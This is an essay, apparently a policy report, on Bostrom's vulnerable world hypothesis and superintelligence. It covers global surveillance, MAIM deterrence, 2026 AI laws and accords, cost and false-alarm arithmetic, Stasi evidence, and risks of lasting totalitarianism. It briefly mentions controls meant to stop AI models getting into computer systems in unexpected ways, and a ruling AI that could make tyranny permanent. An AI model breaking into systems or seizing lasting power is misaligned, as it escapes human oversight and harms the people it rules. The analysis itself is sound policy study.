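If one release of a germ can kill billions, a country that does not monitor its citizens endangers everyone. Bostrom writes that it would be unacceptable for even a single state to refuse to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it values privacy or its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Attackers from stricter countries could also move there.

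The world has about 195 states. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping an effective system running for a decade, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 14 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that none of them lapsed, each would need about a 99.995 per cent chance of success. Civil wars, coups and bankruptcies make that very hard to imagine for the weakest states, whatever agreements they have signed.

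States could join by treaty and accept inspection, as they have in arms control. There is also a precedent for helping other countries with security, since the United States helped secure Russia's nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. But counting missiles is easier than judging whether a government would notice one citizen plotting in a garage. Inspectors would probably have to test the system with harmless mock plots. Bostrom is not optimistic that such agreements can be reached quickly. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. A single holdout can delay an agreement for years, and a country that had agreed may change its mind in the meantime.

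Bostrom points out that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could instead provide the protection in theory, if it were strong enough to force a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. The scheme would not have to be fully legitimate to work. But trying to become that strong could start a war, which is one of the disasters that global governance is supposed to prevent.

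The most complete solution is a singleton, a world order with a single top decision-making agency that nobody can successfully challenge. It might be a world government, a victorious state or the shared superintelligence of a transhuman collective. A singleton could require every region to take part in monitoring and interception, and replace local police who failed. But it would have no outside rival to correct its mistakes.

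In Bostrom's argument, preventive policing has to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and global governance has to solve only problems where failure would devastate civilisation. Neither has to settle matters such as tax rates or fishing quotas. He adds that domestic surveillance without global governance could even make the world less safe, noting that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade its population.

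### Sabotage between states and nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a route between a loose treaty and a world government. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They would rely on rival states to restrain one another, while all of them kept dangerous AI away from terrorists. (Their plan also covers economic and military competitiveness, which has little to do with a lone attacker.)

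Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the world, the others have reason to sabotage the project, whether they expect the state to control the AI or to lose control of it. They could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. A sensible government would expect this and not start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that large data centres are too exposed for any state to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

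They want states to make this standoff safer by agreeing which steps count as escalation and placing data centres far from cities. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI inspector might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing secrets. They describe this as speculative but increasingly plausible.

MAIM would not deter a suicidal individual, and its inventors do not claim it would. It could still help indirectly, since a stalemate might delay superintelligence and give governments a reason to open their data centres to one another. Whether the threat would work is uncertain. In nuclear deterrence, a government can retaliate after an unmistakable missile launch. Under MAIM, it has to act before the rival finishes, relying on intelligence about a training run that may look much like work on a commercial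 product. It risks a war over a harmless project if it acts too early, but if it waits too long, the weights may already exist in several places, and destroying the data centre will not remove them. Better defensive AI could also weaken the threat by making sabotage harder.

For terrorists and other "rogue actors", Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting capabilities rather than intentions. Governments would track chips, help companies protect their model weights, test the companies' safeguards, and require them to verify customers who want dangerous capabilities. This security would be strong enough to stop terrorist groups and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign spies. Keeping those spies out could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, whom American companies need. The weakness of this choice is that a state that steals the weights may then leak them.

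They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This ban is easier to enforce than a voluntary moratorium on AI development, which they dismiss. They argue that states would cheat on a moratorium because their armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify compliance. Publishing a model in secret would serve little purpose, so inspectors do not have to search for violations of the ban, and no army gains much by giving its best tools to terrorists. But by the time anyone sees a violation, it cannot be undone.

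The comparison with uranium has a similar limit. Controlling chips is like controlling uranium before a model exists, but much less so afterwards, because each further copy of a finished model needs only a few chips, while every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium.

### Why the system might have to come first

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a reliable worldwide surveillance system if they waited until a real danger appeared. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week and a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use its result for mass destruction. The authorities might then have days or hours to act, while the system would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support. The warning might come too late if people deny the danger or if governments cannot explain it without revealing the method.

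Suppose the system takes ten years to build, and work starts when the danger becomes clear, one year before anyone can exploit it. Civilisation is then exposed for nine years. If each of those years carries an independent 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one throughout is about 39 per cent. A superintelligence could shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make billions of sensors and every state would have to accept them.

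Bostrom suggests that states could build the capacity for monitoring and interception in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would carry some of the same dangers as using it, because a later government might turn it on for its own purposes. But he thinks building it carefully in calm times might be less risky than building it in a panic after an attack.

Nobody can teach a monitoring system to recognise preparations for an attack that nobody has thought of. But the parts that take longest to set up, such as the sensors, the police units and the agreements between states, do not depend on knowing the method, and the programs that interpret the recordings could be updated within hours. A stronger objection to building such a system is that the danger may never appear, and the effort would then have been wasted. Bostrom accepts that it would be prudent to start with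 partial measures where trouble seems most likely, such as tighter oversight of biotechnology, better protection for whistleblowers and more work on monitoring outbreaks. These would protect against fewer dangers, but governments could introduce them without deciding whether the whole hypothesis is true.

### Laws and agreements in late 2026

Existing measures focus on AI companies and relations between governments. The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it from the European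 market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers could improve safeguards on hosted models well beyond Europe, because few large developers want to lose the European market. But withdrawing a model from the market does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. The threshold is also high for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 used only a little over half the compute needed to reach it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but it has to notice the danger first.

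In the United States, the main new measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The accord therefore covers present-day AI, despite its name. Arnold & Porter also note that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

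The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The controls the White House described are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls address misbehaving models more than users who order them to kill, and they do not apply to developers outside the accord.

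The United States and China have so far promised to talk and to warn each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

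Such a channel could help contain an attack that had already begun, or stop one country from mistaking a criminal's work for an act of war. But the consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

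Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. The article mentions no session of the dialogue. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is very far from a system that every state must join.

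The two countries are meanwhile in dispute over chips. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Such rules could supply part of the record-keeping that a worldwide register needs. But they are meant to keep China behind, so China has little reason to help enforce them.

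The most far-reaching American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prevent the scenario by permanently prohibiting anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

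These penalties are more likely to deter people than a law against mass murder would be, because they apply to executives and engineers, who usually want to stay alive and out of prison. The bill's definition may cause trouble because it covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. A court might find that this includes systems already on sale. An American ban would also not apply to foreign developers. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, alliances and export controls, but it could not force other countries to agree.

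The bill remains a proposal. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass under a Republican-controlled Congress and a president who had resisted calls for more oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions that Republicans then lost ground in the November midterm elections, which may help the sponsors a little. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

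## What strict governance costs

No government has built the worldwide monitoring system that Bostrom describes, and none of the agreements of late 2026 requires one. Estimates of its cost therefore depend on assumptions, though simple arithmetic and the history of one heavily surveilled country can inform them.

### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is still true, but only just. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026, so monitoring everyone would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. That is 0.97 per cent of world GDP in 2025, which was $118.35 trillion according to World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*.

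The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and Bostrom does not break it down. Storing the data could itself be a problem. One video stream at one megabit per second produces 3.9 terabytes a year, or 32 trillion gigabytes for the whole population. The operators would have to delete most of it quickly, so investigators could not look back at how a plot began.

Human staff would cost relatively little. Suppose the software sends a human officer ten minutes of each person's recordings every month. If each officer works 1,800 hours a year, the world would need about nine million of them. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost $182 billion a year, or $22 per person monitored. Other costs would include police units, drones, sensors inside buildings, courts to hear complaints and auditors to check the officers.

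Bostrom thinks the monitoring system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, which would save money on police, courts and prisons. Governments have spent such sums before when they were frightened. He cites an estimate that the nuclear arms race cost the United States alone $9.3 trillion in 2018 dollars, enough to run the system for about eight years.

A superintelligence might make the financial cost of monitoring the easiest to bear. If the world economy grew tenfold and the price per person stayed the same, monitoring would take only 0.1 per cent of GDP. But that growth would not help people whom the system wrongly accused.

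### How many innocent people the system would accuse

Plotters are so rare that a system would mostly accuse innocent people even if it caught every plotter and wrongly flagged only a small share of the other eight billion people each year.

| Innocent people flagged in a year | Number flagged | Per plotter, if 8,000 people plot that year | Per plotter, if 800 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
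| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 | 100 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per person per year would give an innocent person about a 6 per cent chance of at least one accusation over 60 years. Even that rate would be very hard to achieve. If the software judges each person once a minute for 16 waking hours a day, it makes about 350,000 judgements per person per year. To meet the rate, it could raise a false alarm only once in about 350 million judgements, assuming its errors are independent.

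Bostrom predicts that after an easy weapon had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means imprisoning 800,000 innocent people, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the public would have to accept ten times as many. If the 8,000 plotters were spread over a decade, even the 0.01 per cent system would imprison a thousand innocent people for each plotter.

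His prediction is believable, but a policy isn't just merely because frightened voters would tolerate it. The prediction also assumes that the cities have already been destroyed. A government that wanted to act before the first attack would have to defend the same 800,000 imprisonments to people who had never seen such an attack.

Another policy he mentions is to detain anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. With 8,000 plotters and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a flagged person has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. The alarm would therefore justify further investigation but not detention, even under this harsh rule.

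A government could use milder measures than prison against people it only weakly suspects. Bostrom suggests that it could bar them from buying the necessary equipment and materials, or require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Either would be far less cruel to innocent people. But a ban is useless when the materials are available everywhere, and a plotter who has never attracted attention would not be on the list.

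He also describes filtering the alarms by sending each anonymised recording to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities only if at least ten thought it needed investigation. If each citizen independently had a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 20 per cent chance of suspecting a plotter, these panels would clear about 97 per cent of the innocent people, reducing eight million false alarms to about 226,000. They would also clear about 18 of the 8,000 plotters. But if a plot looked exactly like ordinary laboratory work, citizens would suspect both groups equally often and the panels would be useless.

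### Life under observation

Surveillance also affects people who are never accused of anything. Bostrom fears that they might become guarded and conventional if they believed that everything they said was recorded, and that an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. But he thinks that effective control of crime could also help people trust each other and cooperate more freely.

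East Germany provides some evidence on how surveillance affects trust. In the 1980s, around one per cent of its population were unofficial informers for the Stasi, the secret police. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured the effects of this spying on people after German reunification in 1990.

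The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties could mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared counties on either side of the borders between administrative districts. Each district's Stasi office had its own approach to surveillance, while the central government decided nearly all other policy. They also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, so that conditions in the county itself would not distort the result.

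They report effects for an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average density:

- Trust in strangers fell by 0.1 standard deviations.
- Reciprocal behaviour worsened by 0.18 standard deviations, as people became readier to repay harm with harm.
- Income fell by 84 euros a month.
- The share of time that people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points.

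People from more heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. The loss of trust came before the economic damage, which is consistent with the first causing the second, and lower educational attainment seems to explain much of the damage. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an early version of the research, also reported fewer patents per person. The summary of the 2019 version does not mention patents, so that result deserves less weight.

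A fall of 0.1 standard deviations is small for any one person: it would move someone at the median to about the 46th percentile for trust. But the fall affected whole counties and outlasted the Stasi. If worldwide monitoring reduced output by one per cent in similar ways, this hidden cost would be as large as Bostrom's entire budget of $140 a person.

It is hard to say whether his system would do more or less damage than the Stasi. Every East German county had informers, so the research compares counties with more and less spying and cannot show what happens when a free society introduces it. Cameras, unlike informers, cannot betray a friendship, and a system that looked only for mass murder might seem less threatening than the Stasi, which hunted political opponents. On the other hand, his system would watch everyone all the time, which the Stasi never did. The research also doesn't directly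 test whether less crime would restore the lost trust.

Lichter and colleagues note that about 2.7 million people, around a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. People who hated a worldwide monitoring system would have no unmonitored country to move to. In a transhuman collective whose monitors could read implants, they might not even have private thoughts.

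### What science, medicine and defenders would lose

Some restrictions would mean giving up very little. Bostrom doubts that glow-in-the-dark house plants are a good enough reason to let amateurs practise advanced bioengineering, and he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for an easier way to enrich uranium. Restricting a superintelligence would mean giving up much more, because it could help almost every scientist and doctor as well as a murderer.

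Suppose open access would lead to medical advances that save ten million lives a year, and strict rules delay them by a year. Ten million people would die who could have been saved. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold kills at least 1.2 billion people, so the rules save lives on average only if they reduce the chance of one by more than 0.8 percentage points. For a ten-year delay, they would have to reduce it by more than eight points. The rules would do less harm if hospitals and universities kept their access. If these approved users produced 90 per cent of the medical benefit on time, a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough to offset a year's delay for everyone else.

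Bostrom considers a similar cost in his "bleeding world hypothesis", the possibility that the world is losing so much to natural processes, such as ageing, that these losses outweigh the danger from new inventions. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to take this seriously, because many of those people will die while they wait for new inventions.

Access rules can also take tools away from defenders. The American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, including those who used them for security. In the contest model, if defenders' effort falls to a tenth of its previous level, an attempt with a small chance of success becomes about ten times as likely to succeed. Rules that have this effect reduce the expected number of successful attacks only if they also cut the number of attackers who have the system by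 more than a factor of ten.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues that government restriction of open models is currently a greater danger than the models themselves. People can adapt an open model to needs that the large companies ignore, often at lower cost. Anyone with suitable equipment can run one, so a government cannot easily cut off access to information by pressuring a few companies. The institute also fears that restrictions would make the American AI industry less competitive abroad.

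Rules can reduce competition even if they treat every company equally. Suppose a licence requires $10 million of audits and security work a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the licence, while one with $20 million would spend half.

These arguments are strong for models of modest ability. The Cato Institute cites a January 2026 study in which open models had more than 90 per cent of the capabilities of closed ones. That makes open models more valuable to honest users, but near superintelligence it would also make them almost as useful to a murderer as closed ones.

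Supporters of restrictions can reply that anyone who counts the lost benefits must also count the expected deaths from a catastrophe. A one in a thousand chance of 1.2 billion deaths amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths, which is a very large loss to accept in exchange for cheaper and more flexible software. But the reply depends entirely on the probability, because at one in a billion the expected number of deaths is about one.

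### When the benefits exceed the costs

Let v be the probability that a Type-1 vulnerability appears in the next decade and leads to devastation if nobody prevents it. Let r be the share of this risk that a regime of strict governance removes. If L is the loss from devastation and C is the full cost of the regime over the decade, the regime is worthwhile when

v × r × L > C

Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation, a fall of half in world GDP that lasts ten years, sets a minimum for L of five years' output. A regime that costs 1 per cent of output for ten years costs a tenth of a year's output in total, so v × r must exceed 0.1/5, or 2 per cent. The table shows how high v must be for regimes of different cost and effectiveness.

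| Full cost, as a share of world output | Regime removes 90% of the risk | Removes 50% | Removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 4% | 20% |
| 5% | 11% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 22% | 40% | Never worthwhile |

The full cost includes weaker trust, slower research and wrongful arrests, which are much harder to price than cameras. L should also be larger, because the calculation puts no value on the lives lost. If the true loss were ten times as large, every probability in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and the regime that is never worthwhile at the current L would need a v of 20 per cent to be worthwhile. The regime might also become a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe. If the probability of that is s, the regime is worthwhile only if v × r exceeds s + C/L.

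Stopping most attackers does not remove most of the risk, so r is easy to overestimate. On Bostrom's figures, stopping half of 8,000 attackers would achieve as little as winning half of them over, so r would be zero. If a regime stops 99 per cent, the remaining 80 can still devastate civilisation in three of his five cases, and r is only 40 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, the remaining eight succeed in two cases, and r is 60 per cent. A mediocre surveillance state could therefore impose most of the costs of strict governance while providing almost no protection.

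The comparison should also include cheaper measures. Suppose tighter control of DNA synthesis and similar chokepoints costs 0.05 per cent of world output and removes 30 per cent of the risk. With the same minimum loss, these measures are worthwhile if v is above about 0.3 per cent. If universal monitoring costs 5 per cent of output and removes 80 per cent of the risk, the extra 4.95 per cent of output removes another 50 percentage points of the risk, which is worthwhile only if v is above about 20 per cent. Someone who thinks v is 5 per cent should therefore support the chokepoints and oppose the monitoring, unless they put a much higher value on the losses from a catastrophe than the calculation assumes.

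Nobody has measured v. Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the benefits exceed the costs, and says almost nothing about the downsides because they are already well known.

### Who pays and who gains power

If each country had to pay for monitoring its own people, poor countries would spend the largest share of their GDP. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), low-income developing countries have 20 per cent of the world's population but only 4.5 per cent of its GDP, even after adjusting for their lower prices. If monitoring cost the same per person everywhere and totalled 0.97 per cent of world output, it would take about 4.3 per cent of these countries' GDP, compared with 0.3 per cent in advanced economies. Rich countries could cover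 the poor countries' share, which would be about $230 billion a year, or roughly 0.2 per cent of world output. They would have a selfish reason to do so, because a plot in an unmonitored country could kill their citizens too.

False alarms would also be unevenly distributed. Suppose the system wrongly flags 800,000 people a year, and half of them are among the million laboratory workers whose work resembles preparation for an attack. Each of these workers would have a two in five chance of being flagged in a given year, compared with one in 20,000 for anyone else. Some might leave the profession, including people who would otherwise have worked on vaccines.

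Governments could at least compensate people they had wrongly detained. Paying 800,000 people the world's average annual income, about $14,400 each, would cost $11.5 billion, or 0.01 per cent of world output. Compensation would not undo the harm of a year in prison, but governments could hardly claim they were unable to afford it.

The people who run the system would gain the most power. An official who can watch a suspected murderer can also watch a journalist, a judge or the leader of the opposition. Those who decide which institutions may use a superintelligence would also have power over science and business. Companies that sell closed models would benefit from rules that removed their open competitors. The Cato Institute observes that the heads of some of these companies describe open models as inherently risky. Their warnings could still be correct, but regulators should get independent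 evidence before acting on them.

In Bostrom's illustration, software and other people watch the monitoring officers to prevent abuse. This oversight could catch an officer who spied on a former wife. It would do much less to restrain a government that added peaceful protest to the list of forbidden acts, because officers who acted against protesters would be following the rules.

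## Whether strict governance would last

Worldwide monitoring and restricted access would have to keep working for as long as anyone could misuse the dangerous technology. Bostrom says that a vulnerability lasts permanently unless people find an affordable protection or technology declines so far that nobody can make the weapon. Even a collapse might end the vulnerability only temporarily. In his "easy nukes" story, the survivors pass down the secret, and they would rediscover it anyway once they resumed nuclear physics.

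EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of this idea to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Speaking in the House of Lords after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell argued that the world had to abolish war, not just make it rare.

If a regime has the same independent chance f of failing every year, it lasts n years with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
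|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

A yearly failure rate of one per cent would be low for a political institution, but it would give the regime little more than a one in three chance of lasting a century. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, the rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent. The United States Constitution, one of the oldest still in force, took effect in 1789, and the country was in civil war 72 years later.

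The table overstates the risk if people can repair a failure quickly. Suppose each lapse lasts a year, and an unprotected year carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regime that lapses once a century on average then has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years. Ending a police strike restores protection, but restoring governance after a lapse would not remove the threat from a superintelligence whose weights someone had published in the meantime.

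A regime might also get better with practice. If its yearly failure rate starts at one per cent and halves every 20 years, it has about a 75 per cent chance of never failing. But there are several reasons to expect the rate to rise.

### Training gets cheaper

Limits on computing power weaken every year because developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Threefold a year is a reasonable middle figure.

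| Rate of improvement | Fall in computing power needed after five years |
|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 20-fold |
| Halves every 8 months | 180-fold |
| Threefold a year | 240-fold |
| Fourfold a year | 1,000-fold |
| Halves every 5 months | 4,100-fold |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, the $8 million it might cost to train a model like Kimi K2.5 would fall to about $33,000 in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. An angry former employee could borrow that much. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² to cover the same capability. Eight accelerators could do that much computation in about five months, so regulators would have to monitor small offices as well as data centres.

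The first superintelligence might need far more computing power. If it took 10²⁸ operations, threefold annual progress would bring it within reach of those eight accelerators in just over 11 years. That delay would be useful, but much shorter than a century.

Strict governance would probably slow the trend, since many improvements come from large experiments that the rules would forbid. A government could also ban the publication of training methods, but it would then be trying to control ideas as well as chips. Nobody knows how much such measures would slow progress. Even if the computing power needed to train a given model halved only every 14 months, it would fall by a factor of about 380 over a decade.

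### Success makes the danger harder to believe in

Political support could weaken even if the technical limits held, because voters see the yearly cost of a monitoring system but not the attacks it prevents.

The economist Robin Hanson already makes the kind of argument a future parliament might use to cut the budget. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), a reply to Bostrom's paper of the same name, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than a lone person could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors and noted that heavier weapons need big support teams.

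These observations fairly challenge the claim that the danger has been growing steadily. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could do much of the support team's thinking. Once a worldwide regime existed, a flat trend could mean either that the regime was preventing attacks or that nobody was attempting any.

### Broken promises

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union had helped draft it, but expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of the truth from a scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

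The convention had no system of inspections, so it is poor evidence about treaties that do. But germ weapons would be hard to inspect in any case. Peterson and colleagues point out that satellites can gather useful evidence about nuclear weapons work, which is large and conspicuous, while a biological programme may need only a small laboratory and a few people. They also cite the illegal drug trade, which moves enormous sums in secret despite decades of policing, and suggest that an unauthorised weapons laboratory could use the same hidden channels. (They raise the idea of legalising drugs to shrink those channels, though they admit that it is controversial.)

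Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have gone better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are still only nine, and Bostrom reports no known case of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. But a state can leave such an arrangement. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The other nuclear states could tolerate this because they expected to deter North Korea from using the bomb, but they could not tolerate a state that let its citizens use a technology capable of killing billions.

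Even the perfect record against non-state nuclear bombs is limited evidence about the future. If the yearly chance of failure had been 3.6 per cent since 1945, the world would still have had about a one in 20 chance of getting through the 81 years without one. The record therefore cannot rule out much lower rates with any confidence. Showing at the same standard that a regime's yearly failure rate was below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 years of unbroken success, so no government will be able to prove from experience that its system is reliable enough.

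Companies can change their policies faster than states can. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning has some logic, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But every state in a worldwide agreement could make the same argument about its rivals, and a pledge that lapses when a competitor catches up gives no protection in a close race.

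Mutual fear can also wreck an agreement before it starts. Peterson and colleagues want all the major powers to switch on their protective network at the same time. They concede that one power might strike before the others are ready, which gives every power a reason to strike first, even if none wants a war. They see no simple answer.

### Lasting totalitarianism

A regime could also survive intact and itself become the disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on this danger and summarises it in a post on Econlib (2005). He begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao.

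Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or whether we were lucky. He argues that the answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian state lasts only if each new generation of leaders still believes in it. The state could protect their faith by cutting them off from foreign ideas, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it stays open enough to compete, its future leaders see how other people live, and some lose their faith. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders with little risk. Caplan concludes that the greatest political danger is movement towards world government, and the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

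A superintelligence or a transhuman collective might make a totalitarian state permanent. An uploaded leader need not die, and a ruling AI could be copied without changing its aims. *Stable totalitarianism* adds surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber warfare to the technologies that might have this effect. Autonomous weapons seem especially important because dictators have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and shame would not stop a machine from firing. Enhanced rulers' values could still drift, which might end the tyranny or make it worse.

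In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a five per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reaches a figure below one per cent with what it calls a highly simplified calculation. It attributes the fall of past totalitarian states to war, resistance and failed succession. Neither figure measures how much a worldwide monitoring regime would add to the danger, which a government would need to know before building one. Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about totalitarianism.

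Strict governance could be very hard to correct even if it fell short of totalitarianism. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that unhappy citizens would have nowhere to move and that voters would know even less about a world government's policies than they do about their own country's.

### Hanson and Huemer

Hanson mainly objects that Bostrom's paper describes Bostrom's search for new benefits of stronger governance but no similar search for new harms. He worries that policy built around extreme scenarios will turn out badly, citing the lawyers' principle that "bad cases make bad law". It is hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against those that call for less. He would rather improve governments generally, so that people can have the benefits with fewer of the harms.

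A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only if one malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. Hanson's objection is still good, because a government would have to decide whether to build a surveillance system without knowing whether that condition holds.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says a world government might rot or destroy civilisation, but he now worries most about one that works well and has bad values. He had earlier imagined a world government that tied its policies to measurable long-term goals, which might be enough to prevent a collapse. The same system would serve a terrible goal equally well. Past tyrannies wasted resources and lied to themselves about the results, and a superintelligence could help a future tyranny avoid both problems.

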